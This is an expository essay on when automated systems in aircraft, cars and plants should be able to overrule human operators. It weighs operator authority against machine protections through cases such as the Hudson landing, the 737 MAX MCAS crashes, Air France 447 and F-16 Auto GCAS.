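# When automated systems overrule human operators: who decides what is too dangerous, and how the rule should be made public

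## What it means for a machine to overrule its operator

Many aircraft, cars, trains and industrial plants contain automated systems that can act against the operator, meaning the person in control, whether a pilot, a driver, a ship's master or someone in a control room. A machine override happens when the system blocks what the operator is commanding at the time or replaces it with a different action. Engineers build such systems because people tire, miss things and react slowly, but they also keep a person at the controls because no designer can foresee every event. These reasons conflict when the operator and the system respond differently to a danger, and researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about which should prevail.

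Such a disagreement occurred on US Airways Flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people hit a flock of geese near New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain glided it onto the Hudson River. In the last 50 feet he pulled his sidestick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the touchdown, but the nose rose less than he commanded. The aircraft had slowed enough to enter a mode that guards against a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. In that mode, the flight computers can weaken a pilot's nose-up commands. The US transport accident investigator, the NTSB (2025), put the wing's angle at touchdown between 13 and 14 degrees, leaving about 3.5 degrees unused below the maximum of 17.5. The same protection let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. Airbus's training had not covered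 this effect on pilots' commands.

Everyone survived. The NTSB wrote that the protection "attenuated" the captain's final manoeuvre. That word fits better than "inhibiting", which the US aviation regulator, the FAA, used in a later account, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, because the aircraft did respond. The NTSB also found that the aircraft was delivering the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that moment, so it is hard to claim that the captain would have landed more softly without the protection.

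### Six ways to act against an operator

A warning is the mildest way a machine can intervene. A car chimes when the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing fast, and the driver can brake or ignore the chime.

A machine can also resist its operator with a soft limit, a barrier that yields to deliberate effort. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) describes a car whose driver starts to change lanes while a faster vehicle approaches from behind in the next lane. The steering wheel becomes slightly stiffer than usual, but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder.

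A system limits a command when it carries out only part of it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) discusses intelligent speed adaptation, which can restrict engine power to keep a car from exceeding a safe or legal speed. The limit is hard if the driver cannot exceed it however far they press the pedal.

Refusing a command means carrying out none of it. In a stricter version of the lane-change system, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, however hard the driver turns the wheel.

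The machine may also act unasked. Emergency braking systems bring a car to a full stop when the driver has ordered nothing at all.

Finally, a machine can refuse to hand control back. An automated car may keep steering after its driver presses the button to take over, because its sensors have not yet detected hands on the wheel. That design is sensible, since otherwise nobody might be driving, but the same kind of behaviour has killed people. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) recounts the crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya in 1994. During the approach, the pilot unintentionally ordered a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away. He then tried to land anyway and pushed the nose down without following the procedure that cancels the go-around mode. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance, like a gust, and applied a stronger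 control in the opposite direction. The aircraft stalled and crashed. The autopilot was carrying out the pilot's own earlier order and had not calculated that landing was dangerous, so a machine can keep control without assessing risk at all.

Resisting also differs from emergency braking in how the human and the computer divide the work. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank described control as shared when the two work on the same task at the same time, and as traded when they work on it at different times. A stiff steering wheel shares control, since the car's path depends on the driver's force and the computer's at once, while an emergency brake trades it, because the computer alone sets the speed for a few seconds.

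### Levels of automation

A machine's authority to act is usually rated on a ten-level scale that grew out of work by Sheridan and Verplank. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) uses a simplified version of the scale and adds level 6.5, which Inagaki proposed with two colleagues in 1997.

| Level | What the computer does | Who has final authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything | Human |
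| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Human |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Human |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Human |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Human |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time | No longer securely the human |
| 6.5 | Carries it out while announcing what it is going to do | Machine |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always reports | Machine |
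| 8 | Carries it out, then reports only if asked | Machine |
| 9 | Carries it out, then reports only if its own program calls for it | Machine |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the human | Machine |

Final authority is the right to have one's decision carried out when operator and machine disagree. Inagaki places the shift in final authority from operator to machine between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. An operator who is distracted or overloaded, and so most in need of help, therefore loses the decision by default at level 6. The veto's usefulness depends on how long the operator has to use it. Ten seconds may be plenty for a pilot at cruising altitude, but half a second is too short for a driver to use.

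The military has its own names for nearly the same boundary. At a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described two ways of managing drones. Under "management by consent", the operator must approve a decision. Under "management by exemption", the system starts to carry out the decision and the operator may override it.

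Level 6.5 is meant for emergencies that leave no time for a veto. The operator gets an explanation before the system acts but cannot block the action. Without notice, the operator may be confused by the action and work against it, which researchers call an automation surprise. At level 7, the nearest step on the original scale, the explanation comes only afterwards.

A single machine can occupy several levels of the scale at once, because collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out are separate functions. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, gathers and analyses data about nearby aircraft almost entirely by itself, but it only suggests a manoeuvre, which is level 4, and cannot move the controls. The scale ranks machines by how they propose and start actions, so it has no obvious place for a stiffened steering wheel or a weakened sidestick command,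 neither of which starts an action. The six forms above describe those conflicts better than a number does.

### From a sensor reading to an action

Before a machine can overrule its operator on grounds of danger, it needs a risk-interpretation rule, which it uses to determine from measurements whether the situation is dangerous enough. The enhanced ground proximity warning system, which airliners carry to keep them from flying into terrain, illustrates the steps involved. Inagaki describes how it works in the 2005 lecture.

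1. Sensor reading. The system collects the aircraft's position, its barometric altitude, its height above the ground by radio and other air data.
2. Estimate of the situation. It places the aircraft within a stored worldwide database of terrain and airports.
3. Prediction. It continuously computes an envelope of space ahead of the aircraft.
4. Comparison with a threshold. It checks whether that envelope conflicts with the stored terrain, and how soon.
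5. Action. It issues a caution roughly 40 to 60 seconds before a potential conflict and a more urgent warning at roughly 20 to 30 seconds.

Any step in this process can fail. A sensor may be faulty, the database may lack a new mast, or the pilot may already be planning a turn that the prediction leaves out. An emergency braking system in a car must also estimate whether the driver is already responding, and that estimate can be wrong too.

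A system that overrules its operator differs from one that warns only in the last step, when it takes control. The ground proximity system warns the pilot but never moves the controls. A related system for combat aircraft also warns the pilot to pull up, but if the pilot does not respond, the computer takes over and flies the avoidance manoeuvre.

Sensors measure inputs such as height, but a person chooses the trigger threshold, the value at which the rule makes the machine act. Someone decided, probably years before the flight, that 30 seconds was the right moment for an urgent warning. An earlier trigger produces more false activations, in which the machine acts when there is no danger, while a later one risks acting too late to help. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a car's computer could make fewer mistakes about danger by waiting to collect more information, but a driver who depends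 on its warning would then have less time to react. More accurate sensors ease this trade-off but don't remove it, so someone still has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one collision.

When a machine overrules an operator, part of the dispute is between the operator and the machine's designer, who is not there. The philosopher Patrick Lin said at a forum that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", which law and ethics treat differently from decisions people make on the spot. The designer had time, test data and no fear of dying in the next minute, but could only guess at the conditions on the day, which the operator knows.

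Designers' guesses about which warning matters most can be wrong, as they were on Flight 1549. Airbus's designers had ranked ground proximity alerts above the audible low-speed warning, which is reasonable when an aircraft might be about to hit the ground by accident. But the captain was descending to the surface on purpose and needed to know about his speed. The NTSB counted 15 ground proximity alerts between 300 feet and touchdown and no low-speed warning, and judged that the alerts had probably suppressed it. Designers also decide long beforehand to hold back some alarms. In Inagaki's example from commercial aviation, if an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to perhaps 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilot is committed to flying.

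### Authority, ability and responsibility

In ordinary speech, "being in charge" covers authority, ability and responsibility, but it is possible to have one without the others. Authority is permission to act and to have one's decision prevail. Ability is having the skill, information and time to act well. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome.

Suppose a driver is supervising an automated car on an empty motorway, and her attention has wandered after an uneventful hour. The car misreads a lane marking and drifts towards a barrier. She has full authority to seize the wheel at any moment, but almost no ability to prevent the crash, because by the time she understands what is happening, the car has hit the barrier. If the law treats her as the supervisor, she is still responsible. Ito told the forum that ethicists call this position the "moral crumple zone", because the person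 absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

Inagaki and Sheridan also argue that even an operator who understands a situation perfectly may fail when there is too little time. They doubt that it is wise to hold such a person responsible merely because the designers gave them full authority. A person or machine can also have the ability to act without the authority. The ground proximity system can detect a mountain that the crew cannot see in the dark, but it has no authority to steer away. The captain over the Hudson had the skill and was responsible for everyone aboard, but he lacked authority over the last few degrees of pitch.

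People often argue that operators should have the last word because they bear the responsibility. This argument works only if operators will have the time and attention to use that authority. Some may also hesitate to use it because, as Ito observed, a person who overrides a machine and turns out to be wrong runs a huge risk.

### Four positions

Supporters of human-centred automation, a principle associated with the researchers Charles Billings and David Woods, hold that the operator must always have final authority. Others would give the machine that authority in a few predefined emergencies, as Airbus's flight protections do near a stall. Inagaki argues that authority should pass between operator and machine as the situation changes. In his model of engine failure during takeoff, who decides depends partly on the aircraft's speed. A fourth view is that a public body should settle in advance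 when a machine may overrule its operator, and publish the rule, so that the choice is not left to the manufacturer or the operator.

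## The case for leaving the last word to the human operator

Billings (1991) argued for leaving the last word to the human operator in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, written for NASA. Highly automated airliners with two-person crews had then been flying for about ten years. Accident rates had held level or fallen over that time, and he found no evidence that automation had made flying more dangerous. But some accidents followed a new pattern in which the automation worked as designed, but in the wrong mode for the situation, and the crew noticed too late.

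Billings based his remedy, human-centred automation, on the axiom that the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. US aviation rules give the pilot almost unlimited authority to match. He concluded that the operator must be in command, and that "to command effectively, the human operator must be involved", which takes a steady flow of information about what the machine is doing. The machine must also behave predictably, so that the operator can tell a fault from normal behaviour. Billings did not think pilots infallible, and he wanted automation to monitor them too. Ground proximity warning systems fit his principles because they only warn, and he credited them with a sharp drop, after 1975, in the number of sound aircraft that crews flew into the ground.

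Some designers at the time disagreed. Billings quotes the chief of operations for the MD-11, a long-range McDonnell Douglas airliner, as saying that if the designers knew what they wanted the pilot to do, the aircraft should just do it. After most equipment failures, the MD-11 rearranged its own systems and then alerted the crew, which is roughly level 7 on the ten-level scale.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, share Billings's aim but think that an off switch is a poor way to achieve it. Suppose an autopilot has planned a descent that the captain considers too steep. If she can only accept the plan or disconnect the autopilot, she must either fly a path she distrusts or take over by hand during a busy approach, with less help. For Woods and Sarter, final authority means being able to direct the machine, so she should be able to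 correct the part she dislikes while the autopilot carries on with the rest.

Pilots' organisations have taken the same side. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports on a safety forum of the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union, where the union's director of human factors, Helena Reidemar, called automated systems "a tool for the pilot", not a replacement. Her colleague Dave McKenney said that pilots remain ultimately responsible for flying the aircraft. In Britain, the Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* warns that automation will cause problems unless it is human-centred, partly because autopilots now have so many modes, some of which change without any action by the pilot.

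*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) makes the case more bluntly. Under "Defer to People", one of its fourteen design rules, users are responsible for what a system does, so they "must be able to take full control" of it. The researchers drew on 120 articles and revised the rules after 21 practitioners tried them on real designs, but they acknowledge that the rules still need testing in practice. The list is therefore better evidence of what specialists believe than of what keeps people safe.

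### Designers cannot foresee every situation

The oldest argument for the position runs as follows.

1. Designers write a machine's rules in advance, for the situations they can imagine.
2. Some dangerous situations will be ones that nobody imagined.
3. In such a situation the rule may produce the wrong action, and the machine may have no way of detecting this.
4. A person on the scene can sometimes see that the rule doesn't fit, and find something better.
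5. That person must therefore be able to set the rule aside.

Billings supports the claim about unimagined situations with three failures from the late 1980s: a Boeing 747's cargo door gave way, a 737's fuselage failed over Hawaii, and a DC-10's engine broke up before the plane reached Sioux City, Iowa. The DC-10's crew lost their normal flight controls and steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines, and most of the people on board survived. Billings thought that people could cope with such events because they pick out faint signals from noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies with past experience. He added that computers could do these things only in narrow, well-understood domains. The argument is safer without this last claim, which was a judgement about the computers of 1991.

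Pilots also deal with many smaller surprises. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, told a 2026 forum that something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that the pilots usually handle it without fuss (Aerospace America, 2026). Accident statistics leave out these successes and include the cases where a pilot failed to fix a fault.

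This is good evidence for having a pilot aboard. It is weaker evidence about who should prevail when pilot and automation conflict, because no automated system was blocking the DC-10 crew's commands.

In the Nagoya crash of 1994, a pilot pushed against an autopilot that was still carrying out a go-around. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, Europe's regulators had ruled out "instinctive breakout", which lets a pilot disconnect the autopilot by pushing hard on the controls, although the US regulator had approved it. The Europeans sensibly wanted to keep pilots from disturbing the automatic go-around by accident, because they thought of it as an emergency measure for landings in fog so thick that the crew cannot see the runway. They had not planned for a pilot who had selected the go-around by mistake and was trying to land. Learmount writes that the accident would probably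 not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed. The European authorities dropped their requirement in March 1996 as a direct result of the findings.

Designers can't list exceptions they haven't foreseen, so supporters ask for a general power to override instead of a list of permitted cases. Airbus test pilot Terry Lutz, from the other side of the debate, lent this argument some support at the 2012 forum. Discussing the idea of a red button that would recover an aircraft from any loss of control, he said it sounded great, but that testing it in every fringe case would be "very, very difficult".

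The argument is weakest in its claim about the person on the scene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes a local journalist's verdict that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone. It also explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They were on the scene and knew that something unusual was happening, but they were wrong about what it was. A general power to override allows mistakes like theirs as well as rescues, so the case for it depends heavily on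 what the operator can see.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, an automated system kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control. Jalaeian and colleagues use the crashes to show what can happen when automation doesn't defer to people.

The function that did this was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when the wing was already meeting the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Two sensors measured the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time and acted on its reading without checking it. On both flights that sensor gave a falsely steep reading soon after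 takeoff, and MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. When the pilots used the trim switches on the control wheel to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, but it started again about five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the control column did not interrupt MCAS, although it had interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s. False readings of this kind have caused errors in other flight computers too, as on Qantas flight 72.

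Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It expected a crew facing a fault to treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure whose standard procedure includes throwing two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. In principle, then, the pilots had the last word. On the evening before the Indonesian crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, threw the switches and landed safely. The crew on the next morning's flight never threw them. Nobody had told either crew that MCAS existed.

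The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about the problem, and they threw the switches, but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots knew they had the authority to overrule the machine and used it, but they still lacked the ability to recover. They could switch the automation off, so it is a little too simple to say that it overrode them. But Boeing had built the aircraft on a guess about how quickly and correctly pilots would do so, with several alarms going off at once.

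By the time the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing had limited what MCAS could do. It now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree markedly. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, whereas before it could act repeatedly. It can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column, which makes it more like the soft limits on Boeing's other airliners. Pilots are now trained on it.

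A critic could reply that the sensor comparison alone would have prevented both crashes, and I think that is right. But I think it is too hasty to conclude that the crashes are evidence only of careless engineering and leave open the question of who should have authority.

Comparing the sensors deals with a known fault, but the cap on stabiliser movement also helps with faults that nobody has thought of yet, because the pilots are still strong enough to counter MCAS whatever sets it off.

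### Skills that fade without practice

Another argument concerns what happens to operators over years of working with a machine that can correct them.

1. Handling a rare emergency takes understanding and practised skill.
2. People keep both only by doing the task and paying attention to it.
3. Operators who expect the machine to catch their mistakes will do less of the task, or attend to it less.
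4. Machines tend to fail, or hand back control, in the hardest situations.
5. A machine that can overrule its operators therefore leaves them least capable when they matter most.

Billings asked whether pilots who believe that the flight computers protect them from control errors will be less mindful of the aircraft's safe limits. He had some indirect evidence from takeoff accidents at Detroit and Dallas, where the crews apparently did not check that the aircraft was correctly set up and the device that should have warned them did not work. Manufacturers had introduced such devices as a backup, but after years of reliable service crews had come to treat them as the first line of defence.

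The evidence on lost skill comes mostly from aviation training. Woods told the 2012 forum that he and others had warned in the mid-1990s that pilots' skills would erode because the automation worked so well, and that the industry had still not taken this seriously. An audience member complained that airlines expect crews to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by hand, yet normally require them to use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. Woods and Sarter had earlier found that airlines taught a basic set of autopilot modes in the classroom and left pilots to learn the rest, often including the hardest parts, on their own in service.

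Most of this evidence shows the danger of relying on automation, not of letting it overrule the operator. Pilots lose skill because they seldom fly by hand, and they would lose it even if they could switch off the autopilot at any moment. The devices at Detroit and Dallas could only warn, not overrule anyone. A car with emergency braking can overrule its driver, yet she still does nearly all the driving. The obvious remedy is practice, and Pritchett noted that the FAA has issued a safety alert encouraging pilots to fly manually more often.

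The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 bears more directly on machines that can overrule their operators. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. One of the pilots pulled back on his sidestick and kept the nose high. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea about four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The captain of Flight 1549 could pull fully back because the computers prevented a stall, but without that protection the same movement was disastrous on Flight 447. Elish notes that the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where they spent more time monitoring systems than controlling the aircraft. Years of flying with a hard limit had plausibly weakened their sense of where the danger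 lay, but the French investigators also pointed to training, poor communication between the crew and the way the aircraft presented information, and the effects of these causes can't be separated on the evidence of one crash.

### Responsibility and blame

The argument that people probably find most intuitive is about fairness.

1. The operator answers for the outcome.
2. It is unfair to make people answer for something they had no power to prevent.
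3. An operator whom the machine can overrule has no power to prevent the machine's mistakes.
4. The operator must therefore have the last word.

Under US rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. Pritchett argues that a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. She thinks current designs treat pilots badly for this reason. These designs leave pilots to watch for rare failures, which people do poorly, and then to take over at once when one occurs.

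The argument has a logical gap, though. If it is unfair to hold operators responsible while denying them power, giving them more power would end the unfairness, but so would no longer holding them responsible. Billings's axiom and Pritchett's remark both describe the law as it stands, and a legislature could change it. The argument needs some reason to think that responsibility will stay with the operator whatever the law says.

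Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash. In her account, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

After Three Mile Island, newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame. The presidential commission described failings throughout the system, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. Early coverage gave much less attention to the managers who had let a recurring filter problem continue for weeks, or to the designers who had left out the gauge that the operators needed. Elish finds a similar pattern after Flight 447, where US news reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus already knew about icing in the speed sensors and had begun replacing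 them.

Elish's third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman crossing the road, and Uber's system had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. The driver had been looking down shortly before the impact, so she bore some responsibility. But Elish argues that the job required a kind of vigilance that people are known to be bad at, and that the company that designed the job received less of the blame.

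These cases were selected, and Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was their patients' pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to software. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones form most easily right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone knows much about the machine.

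Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people divide blame when they know what happened. In three online experiments, US participants read short stories about a car with a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to monitor the main driver and correct errors. In some stories a person was the main driver and the car was the second, and in others the roles were reversed. A pedestrian died in every story.

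In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was, and how much each had caused the death, on a 100-point scale. The researchers combined the two ratings because they found no significant difference between them. The first experiment, with 786 participants, gave these averages for cars in which a person and a machine shared control.

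| Main driver | Who could step in | What went wrong | Blame on the person | Blame on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Car | Car steered into the pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
| Car | Person | Person steered into the pedestrian | 87 | 16 |
| Person | Car | Neither avoided the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |
| Car | Person | Neither avoided the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver took most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both did, the person took more, even where the car had the last chance to act. The car also seemed to receive less blame when it shared control with a person. In the second experiment, with 779 participants, a fully self-driving car that failed to swerve scored 76 for blame, but a car that made the same mistake under shared control scored 60 as the main driver and 49 as the second driver. Participants in both experiments rated the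 people and the machines as about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the gap. The gap did not appear in the third experiment, in which 973 participants judged dilemmas between killing one pedestrian and killing five.

These results are awkward for the fairness argument. Its main concern is a machine overruling a person who was right, but participants largely spared the person in that case. They were hard on people who made the same mistake as the machine, and it made little difference whether the person or the car had the power to step in. Giving operators the last word would not have protected them from that blame. However, participants knew from the stories exactly who had erred, while the public may wait months to learn that after a real crash. Elish's cases suggest that people assign much of the blame in the meantime. The participants were also reading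 about imaginary accidents online, which is quite different from hearing evidence on a jury.

### Moving responsibility along with authority

The main reply to the fairness argument is that if a machine has the last word, its maker, not the operator, should answer for what it does. Some statutes already free the user of an automated car from liability while the system is driving. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilots and cruise control that Elish wrote with Tim Hwang, found that responsibility had stayed with people even as machines took over more of their actions. It proposed changing liability to reflect how much more designers know about these systems than buyers do. A maker that pays for wrongful overrides also has a good reason to prevent them.

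Awad and colleagues doubt that the courts alone would bring about this shift, since jurors may excuse the manufacturer whenever a person also made a mistake. They compare this to car safety before the 1960s, when manufacturers largely escaped liability for injuries to occupants because courts blamed crashes on careless driving. It took legislation to establish that a car should protect its occupants in a crash.

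A law can decide who pays compensation, but even a well-drafted one can't shift the physical risk, and a pilot whose aircraft is diving has more at stake than liability. The public may also blame someone other than the party the law holds liable. When both the operator and the machine have made mistakes, a law that holds the manufacturer responsible for the machine's decisions must still specify whether the operator should have stepped in during the last few seconds, and on what evidence. Participants judged the person most harshly in cases of this kind.

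The reply also doesn't answer the argument from foresight. A manufacturer that accepts full liability for a crash still didn't see what the pilot saw from the cockpit. Relieving operators of responsibility could also make them less willing to use the power they keep. Awad and colleagues suggest that people might learn not to correct a machine's wrong override, so that the machine gets the blame if there is a crash.

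## The case for giving the machine the last word in defined emergencies

People who want machines to have the last word usually want this only in emergencies that leave a person too little time to notice the danger and act, and for which engineers have already worked out the right response. The harm often falls on passengers, pedestrians or people in other vehicles, who did not choose the operator and cannot take over. Waiting for the operator's consent would then protect the operator's authority by putting those people at greater risk.

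The time available to respond varies widely. Inagaki notes that the TCAS collision-avoidance system advises a manoeuvre 15 to 35 seconds before two aircraft would be closest, and pilots are expected to respond within five seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, and drivers have far less training than pilots. The case for automatic action is therefore stronger in cars, but pilots can also run out of time or lose consciousness. According to IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, the autopilot on an Airbus A350 starts a rapid descent if the cabin loses pressure and the crew does not react within 15 seconds of the alert.

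The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how the right response can be known beforehand. The crew had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, and then strayed into the mountains. When the ground proximity system issued a "pull up" warning, the pilot immediately raised the nose and applied maximum thrust, but nobody retracted the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the speed brakes could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting them extended at maximum thrust. This would override the pilot's earlier command to extend the brakes so that the aircraft could carry out the latest command, to climb.

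### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airbus and Boeing disagree about what a computer should do when a pilot is about to stall the aircraft. Suppose a crew flying slowly gets a terrain warning, and the pilot pulls the controls all the way back. This raises the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and an Airbus A320 responds differently from a Boeing 777.

| Stage | Airbus A320: hard limit | Boeing 777: soft limit |
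|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Pulling back makes the aircraft curve upwards | Pulling back raises the nose with ordinary effort |
| The wing nears a stall | The sidestick now sets the angle of attack directly | The control column becomes harder to pull, then shakes |
| The pilot keeps pulling | The angle rises to a fixed maximum below the stall and stops there | The angle keeps rising, and the pilot can stall the aircraft |
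| Thrust | The computer applies full thrust, wherever the pilot has set the levers | The autothrottle can add thrust if the crew has left it armed |
| Key sensors or computers fail | The limit drops out, leaving a stall warning | The added resistance drops out, leaving a stall warning |

Young, Stanton and Harris explain in *Driving automation* that Airbus wants to keep pilots from exceeding safe limits by accident, for instance in a panic. Boeing treats automation as a tool for the pilot, who may have a good reason to go beyond the normal limits. On the Boeing 777, for example, the controls resist a bank steeper than about 35 degrees, but the pilot can still force a steeper one.

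The Airbus limits also have exceptions. On Flight 1549, the nose stopped short of the permitted maximum because the protection also damps slow swings in speed and height. The automatic full thrust switches off in the last 100 feet before landing because it could interfere with a normal touchdown. Higher up, certification conditions reproduced in Justia's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) require that pilots be able to fly at normal landing speeds and make the usual manoeuvres without triggering it.

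Young and colleagues support Boeing's side with the case of a Boeing 747 that lost an engine near San Francisco in 1985 and fell more than 30,000 feet. The captain pulled out of the dive, but his control inputs took the aircraft beyond its normal limits and badly damaged it. They argue that a hard limit would have made the recovery impossible, though they concede that an Airbus might never have entered the dive.

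An A320 landing at Bilbao in 2001 is a clearer case of a hard limit hindering a crew. The aircraft met turbulence just before touchdown, and the crew tried to abort the landing. The angle-of-attack protection stopped the nose from rising as they commanded, and the aircraft hit the runway so hard that it was wrecked, although everyone survived. Airbus later changed the software to make a sudden gust less likely to trigger the protection.

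The 1988 crash of an A320 at an air show in Habsheim, France, is harder to interpret. Young and colleagues blame the computer, which they think treated a low pass as a landing and throttled back the engines. The official French inquiry blamed the crew for flying too low and too slowly with the engines idling, and for adding power too late. If the inquiry is right, a softer limit would have helped little, because the aircraft was already close to a stall and lacked the thrust to climb.

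Young and colleagues also compared about 20 years of accidents that destroyed modern airliners, but the numbers are too small and too mixed to settle which design is safer. They classed six Airbus accidents and three Boeing accidents as related to automation, which seems to favour soft limits. But ten of the other accidents involved Boeings and six involved Airbuses, and they did not adjust for how many aircraft each maker had in service or how often those aircraft flew. At least three of the six automation-related Airbus accidents arose because crews misunderstood or wrongly set an autopilot mode, which can happen with either kind of limit.

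### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft offer better evidence for automatic action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot was unconscious and could not respond when a cockpit voice called "altitude" and then told him to pull up, or when his instructor shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

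The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This order determines what the system does in uncertain cases. It does not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, if the aircraft is refuelling in the air, or if the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre safely. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written for a civilian version, explains that the second requirement matters because pilots switch off systems that keep interrupting them, and so lose the protection.

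Auto GCAS also avoids interfering by waiting until the last moment. Designers needed to know how late that could be, so in a 1995 study pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground. They concluded that an alert pilot would pull up with at least 1.5 seconds to spare, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time than that does not count as a nuisance.

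This rule avoids most of the conflict between pilot and machine, because the pilots the system overrides are mostly unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. But it leaves little margin for error if the stored terrain map or the prediction is wrong.

Pilots still wanted final authority, and the test team at first let them override the system at any time. The team changed its mind after flight tests, as the engineer Mark Skoog explained in remarks reproduced by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Even a 0.3-second push in the wrong direction during a recovery could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The team therefore stopped pilots from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery, but let them pull up harder. Pilots can also cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

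Woods and Sarter's objection to providing only an off switch makes sense for a descent lasting several minutes. But in a recovery lasting a few seconds, the pilot's partial corrections made the outcome worse, so a way to cancel the automation completely was safer than shared control.

In the newest available count, an executive at Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, as quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. An undated page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* team gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. Before the Air Force introduced the system in late 2014, about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths occurred when pilots flew undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

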